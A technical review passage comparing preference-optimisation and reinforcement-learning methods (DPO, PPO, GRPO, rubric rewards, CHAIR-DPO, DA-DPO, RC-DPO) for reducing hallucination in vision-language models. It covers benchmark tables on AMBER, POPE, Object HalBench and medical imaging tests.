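| LLaVA-RLHF 7B | 46.6% | 71% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 31.8% | 52% | 51.0% |
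| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | 38.6% | 64% | 44.7% |

LLaVA-RLHF started from LLaVA-SFT+, but the paper lists it as an addition to LLaVA-1.5, which makes it seem that PPO increased hallucination. LLaVA-SFT+ was fine-tuned on about 220,000 examples, compared with 665,000 for LLaVA-1.5. The 7B version of LLaVA-RLHF also receives images with just over half as many pixels as those LLaVA-1.5 receives. It could easily hallucinate more than LLaVA-1.5 even if PPO had reduced its hallucination.

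The retest leaves out LLaVA-SFT+, so it cannot isolate the effect of PPO, which hardly changed the hallucination rate in the original tests. This PPO system appears to have failed to reduce hallucination, but the 12-point gap on AMBER does not measure harm from reinforcement learning.

LLaVA-RLHF and DPO systems such as RLAIF-V differ in their base models and labels as well as their algorithms, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of the algorithm.

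### GRPO and rewards that need no training

Newer work on reinforcement learning mostly uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, explain how it works. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, and each receives a reward R_i. The advantage is

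A_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy answers "Is there a chair?" five times and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two answers are right, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answers an advantage of 1.22 and the wrong ones −0.82. If all five answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that prompt don't change the policy. As in PPO, the loss includes a KL penalty and limits how far a single update can change an answer's probability.

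Like RLOO, GRPO does not use a value network. Whether it needs a reward model depends on the task. A program can check the answer to a geometry problem or a yes/no question, but scoring a free-form description usually requires another model. When a program does the scoring, GRPO is reinforcement learning without a trained reward model, so it does not fit neatly into either direct or reward-model training.

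Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Staying VIGILant*, compared GRPO with their own method, VIGIL, on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. VIGIL combines DPO with a version of mDPO's image pair. It blocks the text tokens' attention to the image instead of cropping the image, and trains the model to assign the preferred answer a higher probability when attention is intact than when it is blocked. This extra term gets less weight when the answer's probability already depends strongly on the image. GRPO's reward was accuracy on POPE questions.

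| Training | POPE, adversarial | MMHal-Bench | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 80.5 | 34.5 | 48.2 |
| Plain DPO | 82.8 | 36.8 | 48.0 |
| GRPO | 84.1 | 37.5 | 50.1 |
| VIGIL | 86.9 | 40.2 | 49.5 |

(MathVista tests mathematical reasoning about images. The MMHal-Bench scores are not on the usual scale from 0 to 6.)

GRPO did better than plain DPO on all three tests, so VIGIL's lead must come from what it adds to DPO. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless take the lower half of the table as support for DPO. The GRPO version had no term comparing the model with and without the image, and a fair test would have included one. The researchers argue that this would take a lot of computation, since every answer in a group would need a counterpart without the image.

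The POPE figures also call for caution. GRPO's reward came from the same kind of question as those in POPE, which gives it an advantage on that test. The paper also reports identical adversarial POPE scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, before training and after each of three methods, which looks like a copying error.

A deeper objection to GRPO is that a model can be rewarded for a correct final answer without using the image. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 2,100 geometry problems after replacing every diagram with a blank or unrelated image. Accuracy on normal test problems still rose, and in some of their experiments, training on damaged inputs worked better than normal training. The effect may be smaller for photographs, because the text of a geometry problem often contains much of what is needed to solve it. The same objection applies to DPO,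 because Bunny learned as much from its preference pairs without the images as with them.

### Does a reward model choose better pairs?

A reward model can also select the pairs for DPO, which combines the two approaches. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) included a control with random pairs to test how much the selection matters.

Their unusually small reward model is a linear layer trained on the internal states of a frozen Qwen3-VL. It learns to score a caption from the web above an altered copy, such as one that changes a red fence to a blue one, so the training needs no human labelling.

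For the DPO experiment, Qwen3-VL-2B wrote several answers to each prompt, and the team built pairs from them in three ways. An automatic check compared captions with COCO's object labels and other answers with the known solution. The reward model picked its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. In the control, both the answers and the choice of the preferred one were random. These are the results on 500 captions:

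| Pairs chosen by | Number of pairs | CHAIRi | CHAIRs | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 8.3% | 44.6% | 245 |
| Automatic check | 3,462 | 7.3% | 41.4% | 242 |
| Reward model | 2,000 | 7.9% | 39.0% | 228 |
| Random choice | 1,999 | 8.2% | 41.2% | 245 |

The automatic check did better on CHAIRi and the reward model did better on CHAIRs, though the reward model's captions were also 7% shorter. Training on random pairs removed the invented objects from 17 of the 500 captions, even though such pairs should teach the model nothing consistent, because each answer is as likely to be preferred as rejected. The automatic check removed them from 16 captions and the reward model from 28. Li and colleagues conclude that they have not shown that the selection has any effect.

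This control is valuable because studies such as IRIS lack one. The labels may explain little of a three-point drop in CHAIRs after DPO.

Labels can still matter, though. The training here was mild, and fewer than a third of the automatically checked pairs concerned captions. In RLAIF-V's experiments, changing only how the labeller scored answers made a large difference.

Li and colleagues had more success using a reward model to choose among finished captions. After they retrained the linear layer on the policy's own answers, labelled by the automatic check, choosing the best of 16 captions lowered CHAIRs by 5.1 points compared with the model's single most likely caption. The version trained on altered web captions brought no improvement. Yet on VL-RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, that version did better, with 66.9% correct compared with 61.5% for the retrained one. A high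 score on such a test evidently does not guarantee that a reward model can recognise the errors of a particular policy. (CHAIR supplied both the training labels and the final measure, so the gain covers only COCO objects.)

### Rubrics

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also scores answers without training a reward model, using a checklist for each image and prompt. Strong models draft these checklists, called rubrics. Each item is labelled essential or additional and has a reference answer and a weight from 1 to 3. A judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, gives each item no, half or full credit, and the reward is the weighted sum.

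For the picture of the dog, the rubric might give 3 points for the dog's colour, 2 for the rug and 1 for the empty chair. A perfect answer scores 6, and one that gets only the chair right scores 1. The method requires a difference of at least 5 points, so these scores are just far enough apart for the answers to form a pair. The preferred answer must also meet nearly all the essential criteria, and the rejected one must clearly fail some of them.

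The policy, also Qwen3-VL-30B, generated 32 answers to each prompt and was then trained with DPO on pairs of these answers. Its average score on three tests of diagrams, charts and visual reasoning rose from 81.14 to 82.69. When the pairs depended only on whether the final answer was right, the average fell to 75.82. Both versions used the policy's own answers, so on-policy data alone was not enough to improve the score. A response can misread the chart and still reach the right answer, and a check of only the final answer would then mark that response as preferred.

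None of the three tests measures hallucination. The nearest evidence is a perception score on the team's own benchmark, which rose from 56.26 to 62.82 after training on a larger set of rubrics. Rubrics also raised the judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 65.5% to 73.5% without any training. The judge's scores could also serve as rewards in GRPO, which Yu and colleagues name as the next step.

### What developers use

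DPO is common among developers of open models. Yu and colleagues at Huawei cite the technical reports on InternVL3.5, MiMo-VL, Keye-VL 1.5 and Qwen3-VL as examples of aligning models with DPO. MiniCPM-V's developers used it with preference pairs built by RLAIF-V's method. These examples do not show how much DPO contributed to the finished models, and the developers may have used reinforcement learning at other stages.

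The two approaches may well suit different tasks. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers applying reinforcement learning to vision-language models concentrate on visual mathematics, usually with GRPO. Mathematical answers are easy to check automatically, so a developer could reasonably use GRPO for mathematics and DPO for descriptions.

### The best case for each approach

DPO's main advantage is that it achieves similar results with a much simpler training setup. In the Apple study, DPO matched PPO on MMHal-Bench-V using 17,000 pairs and two networks, and it worked with a dataset on which PPO and RLOO collapsed. DPO systems also account for most of the lowest hallucination rates on AMBER and Object HalBench in studies of LLaVA-1.5. These rates are limited evidence of DPO's advantage, because few groups have tried anything else. Of the nine earlier training methods in Yang and colleagues'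 comparison, only LLaVA-RLHF used PPO.

Some evidence favours reward models. PPO matched DPO on MMHal-Bench-V even though its reward model did little better than chance on RLHF-V's preference pairs, and FGAIF's results suggest that rewarding each part of an answer separately would help considerably. A reward model can also judge new answers. On M-HalDetect, using one to select the best of 64 answers gave slightly more truthful text than direct training, but took much more computation.

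The judges used to build DPO pairs have improved greatly since LLaVA-RLHF, but the PPO and RLOO runs above did not benefit from these improvements. Amirloo and colleagues suggest using RLAIF-V's claim-by-claim check as the reward for reinforcement learning. This would also be a much fairer test of DPO if both methods used the same labeller, base model and prompts.

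## What is lost: detail, general ability and transfer to new settings

A model can lower its hallucination rate by reading images better or by leaving out whatever it is unsure of. Leaving things out also removes correct details, as when preference training with OPA-DPO reduced the share of objects in an image that LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned. Training can also weaken abilities that hallucination benchmarks do not measure, and a method developed on everyday photographs may not work on X-rays.

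### Better sight or more caution

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) presents CHAIR-DPO, which uses the CHAIR measure to choose preference pairs. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and an object detector lists which of COCO's 80 kinds of object are in the image. The answer with the lower CHAIRi is preferred. The team drops pairs with equal scores, nearly 90% of the data, and trains on the remaining 70,000 pairs with ordinary DPO.

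They compare the result with REVERSE, a method from *Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) that does not use preference pairs. REVERSE fine-tunes a model to mark each key phrase it writes as confident or doubtful. If the probability of the "doubtful" mark exceeds a threshold, the model goes back and rewrites the passage. A lower threshold makes the model more cautious.

The table gives AMBER results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last column is a rough estimate, calculated from CHAIR and coverage, of how many absent objects the model mentions for every 100 objects in the picture.

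| Version | Hallucination rate | CHAIR | Coverage | Invented objects per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.0% | 7.6% | 51.7% | 4.3 |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.5 | 18.4% | 3.8% | 48.7% | 1.9 |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.2 | 14.7% | 3.0% | 46.6% | 1.4 |
| REVERSE, default threshold | 30.4% | 6.0% | 52.2% | 3.3 |
| REVERSE, strict threshold | 10.2% | 4.0% | 26.9% | 1.1 |

With β = 0.2, CHAIR-DPO lost 5.1 points of coverage, while the strict version of REVERSE lost 24.8. CHAIR-DPO's answers mention about a tenth fewer real objects and two thirds fewer invented ones. Removing the same number of mentions at random would lower the hallucination rate only from 35% to about 31%. LLaVA therefore learned which mentions to drop, but it could have done so by dropping its lowest-confidence mentions, without recognising objects any better.

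The two REVERSE rows come from the same trained model with different thresholds, so the fall from 30.4% to 10.2% must come from greater caution rather than better perception of the image. The stricter threshold also lowered the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 47% to 30%. On HaloQuest, it raised accuracy from 26.9% to 58.8% on questions where the image gives too little information to answer, but lowered accuracy from 31.5% to 18.7% on visually difficult questions. The original model scored 39.5% on those difficult questions.

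Compagnoni and colleagues list REVERSE only at its strict setting, so it appears to lose more coverage than it has to. At its default setting, REVERSE kept all of LLaVA's coverage but removed far fewer errors than CHAIR-DPO.

### Training and testing on the same measure

CHAIR-DPO uses CHAIR to rank the training pairs, to choose which version of the model to keep (the one with the lowest CHAIRi on 500 held-out examples), and to score the final model. Any gap in the measure therefore affects both the training and the test. For example, rugs are not among COCO's 80 kinds of object, so a description of a dog on a rug gets the same score whether it mentions the rug, leaves it out or invents a second one.

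With CHAIR-DPO, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 50.6% to 14.4% on COCO photographs (a 72% reduction) and from 47.4% to 8.6% on Object HalBench (82%). Both tests use the same 80 kinds of object as the training pairs. AMBER is more independent because it uses other images and covers many more kinds of object. The reduction there was 58%, which suggests that much of the gain carries over but some of it is specific to COCO objects. Like the other two tests, AMBER's descriptive test checks only objects, so none of these results shows whether CHAIR-DPO reduced errors in colour, number or position.

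In one of the paper's examples, training removed concrete objects from a description and added a guess that CHAIR cannot count. The original LLaVA describes a laptop on a desk with a cup, a mouse, a phone and a pair of scissors. After training, it mentions only the laptop and the cup, although the researchers had not marked any of the other three objects as hallucinated. The new description also suggests that the presentation on the screen is for a business meeting.

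Tests of general ability gave mixed results. LLaVA-1.5-7B's perception score on MME, a broad set of yes/no questions about images, rose from 1,474 to 1,519, but its accuracy on questions about diagrams fell from 56.4% to 54.7%. LLaVA-MORE-8B, which uses a newer language model, fell on both, from 1,532 to 1,413 on MME perception and from 61.8% to 59.0% on diagrams. Compagnoni and colleagues consider these losses acceptable in exchange for fewer hallucinations. They did not run a control trained only on randomly labelled pairs, the kind that produced a surprising drop in CHAIRs in the Qwen3-VL experiment.

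### Overfitting to easy pairs

*DA-DPO* traces the loss of general ability to preference pairs that are too easy. If the picture shows a dog, an answer about a cat is easy to reject, but rejecting one that gets the collar's colour wrong requires a closer look. The researchers held back a tenth of their data, sorted it by estimated difficulty and tracked the implicit rewards during training. The reward gap between preferred and rejected answers grew much more for easy pairs than for hard ones.

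Their remedy is to give every pair its own β. CLIP measures how well each answer matches the image, and LLaVA-1.5 calculates each answer's log-probability. For both models, the researchers subtract the rejected answer's score from the preferred one's and convert the difference to a number between 0 and 1, based on how it compares with the rest of the dataset. This gives two values, g_CLIP and g_LLaVA, which are high for easy pairs. Then

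β for the pair = 0.2 × (1 + 0.53 · g_CLIP + 0.47 · g_LLaVA)

The weights 0.53 and 0.47 reflect how often each model scores the preferred answer higher. An easy pair with values of 0.9 and 0.8 gets a β of 0.37, and a hard pair with 0.2 and 0.1 gets 0.23.

With a higher β for easy pairs, the model learns quickly from them and then mostly stops, while hard pairs continue to affect it. The strength of a DPO update is β · σ(−margin), which starts at 0.185 for the easy pair and 0.115 for the hard one. But the easy pair's margin also grows faster. Once training has widened the difference between the two answers' log ratios to 10, the strengths are 0.009 for the easy pair and 0.021 for the hard one.

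The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 180,000 pairs from an existing dataset called BPO:

| Training | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage | LLaVA-Bench | GQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 51.0% | 63.8 | 62.0% | 66.1% |
| Plain DPO, β = 0.1 | 35.7% | 58.4% | 70.5 | 45.3% | 57.8% |
| Plain DPO, β = 0.2 | 30.0% | 58.5% | – | 58.5% | 47.9% |
| Plain DPO, β = 0.3 | 29.4% | 56.6% | – | 56.8% | 54.7% |
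| DA-DPO | 28.0% | 57.4% | 75.4 | 59.8% | 64.8% |

With β = 0.1, plain DPO lost nearly 17 points on GQA, which tests general understanding of images, while barely reducing hallucination. The paper's main comparison is between this version and DA-DPO, whose hallucination rate was 7.7 points lower and whose LLaVA-Bench score was 4.9 points higher.

Much of this difference comes from the choice of β. DA-DPO's β values range from 0.2 to 0.4 and average about 0.3, and plain DPO with β = 0.3 had a hallucination rate of 29.4%. At that setting, the difference between the two methods is 14 descriptions out of 1,004. The benefit of adjusting β by difficulty is clearer on SEED-Bench, where DA-DPO was at least seven points ahead of plain DPO at all four values of β the researchers tried. They did not publish LLaVA-Bench scores for the other values, so some of the LLaVA-Bench gain could also come from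 β.

It is also uncertain whether easy pairs cause the damage. The researchers split the data into quarters by difficulty, as ranked by LLaVA, and trained a separate model on each. The hardest quarter gave a hallucination rate of 35.4% and the easiest 32.4%. Training without the easiest 25% of pairs gave a rate of 37.8%, higher than training on all the data.

LLaVA-1.5 mentioned more real objects after training, so its lower hallucination rate did not come from giving less detail. Newer models covered fewer real objects after training. With DA-DPO, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's coverage fell from 74.8% to 64.1% as its hallucination rate fell from 70.4% to 51.8%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost about as much coverage, and its F1 score on POPE fell from 88.6 to 80.6. One possible reason is that BPO's preferred answers name more objects than LLaVA-1.5 normally does but fewer than the newer models do. Good results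 on LLaVA-1.5, which most studies of hallucination use, may therefore be a poor guide to how the same preference pairs would affect a stronger model.

### Medical images

In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested nine versions of DPO on two medical models, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision. They sampled 10,000 instructions from each model's original training data and used them for all methods, including ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

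Five of the versions compare only answers. Two of these use the reference answer as the preferred one, and the rejected one is either a copy with errors inserted by GPT-4o or the model's own answer to a noisy image. Two more add a fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer, and the fifth uses the best and worst of 20 answers from the model itself. Another two versions keep the answer fixed and compare the original image with a noisy one. The noise covers either the whole image or only the medically relevant region. The last two, mDPO and MMedPO, alter both image and answer. MMedPO was the only one of the nine designed for medicine.

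The tests cover questions about radiology and pathology images, captions for 164 medical images and reports on 1,031 chest X-rays. For captions and reports, GPT-4o compares the model's text with single statements from a reference. Completeness measures how many of these statements the text supports, and contradiction how many it conflicts with. A selection of results for LLaVA-Med, in per cent:

| Training | Questions, accuracy | Captions, completeness | Captions, contradiction | Reports, completeness | Reports, contradiction |
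|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 9.1 | 19.6 | 15.8 | 11.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41.0 | 9.7 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 13.6 |
| Errors inserted by GPT-4o | 41.3 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 11.0 | 12.4 |
| The same, with fine-tuning loss | 42.0 | 10.7 | 19.2 | 13.1 | 11.0 |
| Noisy image, same answer | 40.0 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 12.8 |
| mDPO | 41.9 | 10.4 | 20.6 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| MMedPO | 40.1 | 11.4 | 12.8 | 10.8 | 12.7 |

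All nine versions of direct preference optimisation increased the number of questions the model answered correctly, but only three did better than supervised fine-tuning. With HuatuoGPT-Vision, four did. Kim and colleagues conclude that much of the gain may come from additional training of any kind. No version was best in every test, and several that improved LLaVA-Med's captions made its reports less complete.

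The noisy-image version also reduced both errors and detail, halving the contradictions in captions but making them less complete. A statement the caption does not address counts as neither supported nor contradicted, so a vague caption can avoid contradictions.

DPO was also more sensitive to overtraining than supervised fine-tuning. When DPO used errors inserted by GPT-4o, LLaVA-Med's accuracy on questions was 41% after three passes through the data and 35% after five, below the untrained model's 39%. With supervised fine-tuning, its accuracy stayed at about 42%. HuatuoGPT-Vision was more stable than LLaVA-Med.

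A physician and a medical student then checked 40 captions and 40 reports from each of four versions of LLaVA-Med. The table shows the share with severe or minor misreadings of the image:

| Training | Captions, severe | Captions, minor | Reports, severe | Reports, minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 15.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 85.0% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 17.5% |
| Errors inserted by GPT-4o | 50.0% | 30.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
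| MMedPO | 67.5% | 17.5% | 60.0% | 35.0% |

(The paper's introduction gives the untrained model's severe errors in captions as 90%, which is the total of severe and minor errors.)

Here DPO did much better than supervised fine-tuning, with 20 severe errors in 40 captions compared with 34. This conflicts with the conclusion that extra training explains most of the benefit, and automatic scores may have missed some of DPO's benefit. But most outputs still contained an error, and half of the captions from the best version were severely wrong.

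The remaining errors are basic. The models confuse left and right, mistake one part of the body for another or misidentify the type of image, such as by calling a pathology slide a clinical photograph. Their reports also became less specific. Of 40 reports, the number naming only a broad region, such as "right lung" instead of "right lower lobe", rose from 9 to 22 after DPO with GPT-4o's errors, and to 24 after supervised fine-tuning.

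Kim and colleagues built new pairs to target these errors. They used GPT-4o to change only one key term in a correct answer, such as "right" to "left". For image pairs, they searched for a similar picture that differed in the same respect. With 10,000 such examples, LLaVA-Med's accuracy on questions reached 45.6%, against 42.0% for the best existing version of DPO and 41.0% for supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy rose from 49.8% without training to 69.0% on questions about the type of image, and from 26.6% to 36.0% on questions about left, right and other positions.

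Results were almost the same whether the loss compared answers, images or both (45.4% to 45.6%), so the gain came from the data. They improved clearly even though the pairs differed in a single word, which one would expect to cause likelihood displacement. Part of the gain may come from the team's choice of examples, since it did not run supervised fine-tuning on the same examples. The team also tested the new pairs only on questions, although the experts had found the errors in captions and reports.

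### Models that reason before they answer

Some newer vision-language models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. DPO normally treats the two parts as a single text, and Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Matters* that it then learns mainly from the answer. When they trained such a model with OPA-DPO, the preference for the better text grew faster in the answer than in the reasoning. They also tried pairs that differed only in the answer, and the hallucination rate was close to that of normal OPA-DPO, so the reasoning in ordinary pairs had apparently added little.

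Most of the remaining hallucinations were in the reasoning. In the measurements, answers contained no invented objects when the reasoning contained none, and errors in the answer became more frequent as errors in the reasoning did. This doesn't prove that one causes the other, because the model could misidentify a hard-to-recognise object in both places. But final answers often repeat the reasoning almost word for word, so errors probably carry over.

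Their method, RC-DPO (reasoning-conditioned DPO), adds a second term to the ordinary DPO loss. Let a be the preferred final answer, c⁺ sound reasoning and c⁻ damaged reasoning. The term is

−log σ( β log [ π_θ(a | m, x, c⁺) / π_ref(a | m, x, c⁺) ] − β log [ π_θ(a | m, x, c⁻) / π_ref(a | m, x, c⁻) ] )

and has a weight of 0.1. It has the same form as mDPO's image pair, with reasoning in place of the image, and Z does not cancel here either. The term teaches the model to rely on sound reasoning when it writes the answer. It does not directly make sound reasoning more likely, which is still the job of the ordinary DPO term. Removing it nevertheless raised the hallucination rate more than removing any other component did.

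The model explores different sequences of steps to find sound reasoning, and Qwen3-VL scores the completed attempts. For the damaged version, a program takes another of the model's attempts and deletes the 20% of words that depended most on the image. "A brown dog lies on a rug" might become "a brown lies on a rug". The resulting text is often ungrammatical, so the model could learn to avoid ungrammatical sentences instead of unsupported claims.

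Kong and colleagues trained four reasoning models with 7 billion parameters each. These are the CHAIRs results on Object HalBench:

| Training | R1-Onevision | MM-Eureka | ThinkLite-VL | OpenVLThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7% | 34.0% | 30.7% | 31.7% |
| RLAIF-V | 38.0% | 33.3% | 33.0% | 27.3% |
| OPA-DPO | 40.0% | 29.0% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| RC-DPO | 21.7% | 21.3% | 18.7% | 24.3% |

RC-DPO removed the invented objects from 45 of R1-Onevision's 300 descriptions and 38 of MM-Eureka's. RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO, which had greatly reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5, had little effect on most of these models and made R1-Onevision slightly worse. Kong and colleagues adapted both methods themselves and may not have found the best settings. RC-DPO also begins by fine-tuning on 10,000 step-by-step answers, so part of its advantage could come from the new answer format.

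Coverage fell again. On AMBER, R1-Onevision's hallucination rate dropped from 35.6% to 20.8% and its coverage from 63.7% to 59.5%. MM-Eureka's hallucination rate dropped from 21.2% to 16.2% and its coverage from 59.3% to 56.2%. Kong and colleagues also tested MM-Eureka's general ability, and its scores on MME and on a mixed set of multiple-choice questions rose slightly.

Yes/no questions give some evidence that the improvement involved more than caution. The accuracy and F1 scores on POPE's adversarial questions imply that R1-Onevision confirmed about 75% of the objects that were present both before and after training, while its wrong "yes" answers about absent objects fell from about 22% to 6%. A model that had only become more reluctant to say "yes" would also have missed more of the objects that were present. MM-Eureka, by contrast, said "yes" more often after training, both for objects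 that were present (79%, up from 74%) and for absent ones (7%, up from 4%).
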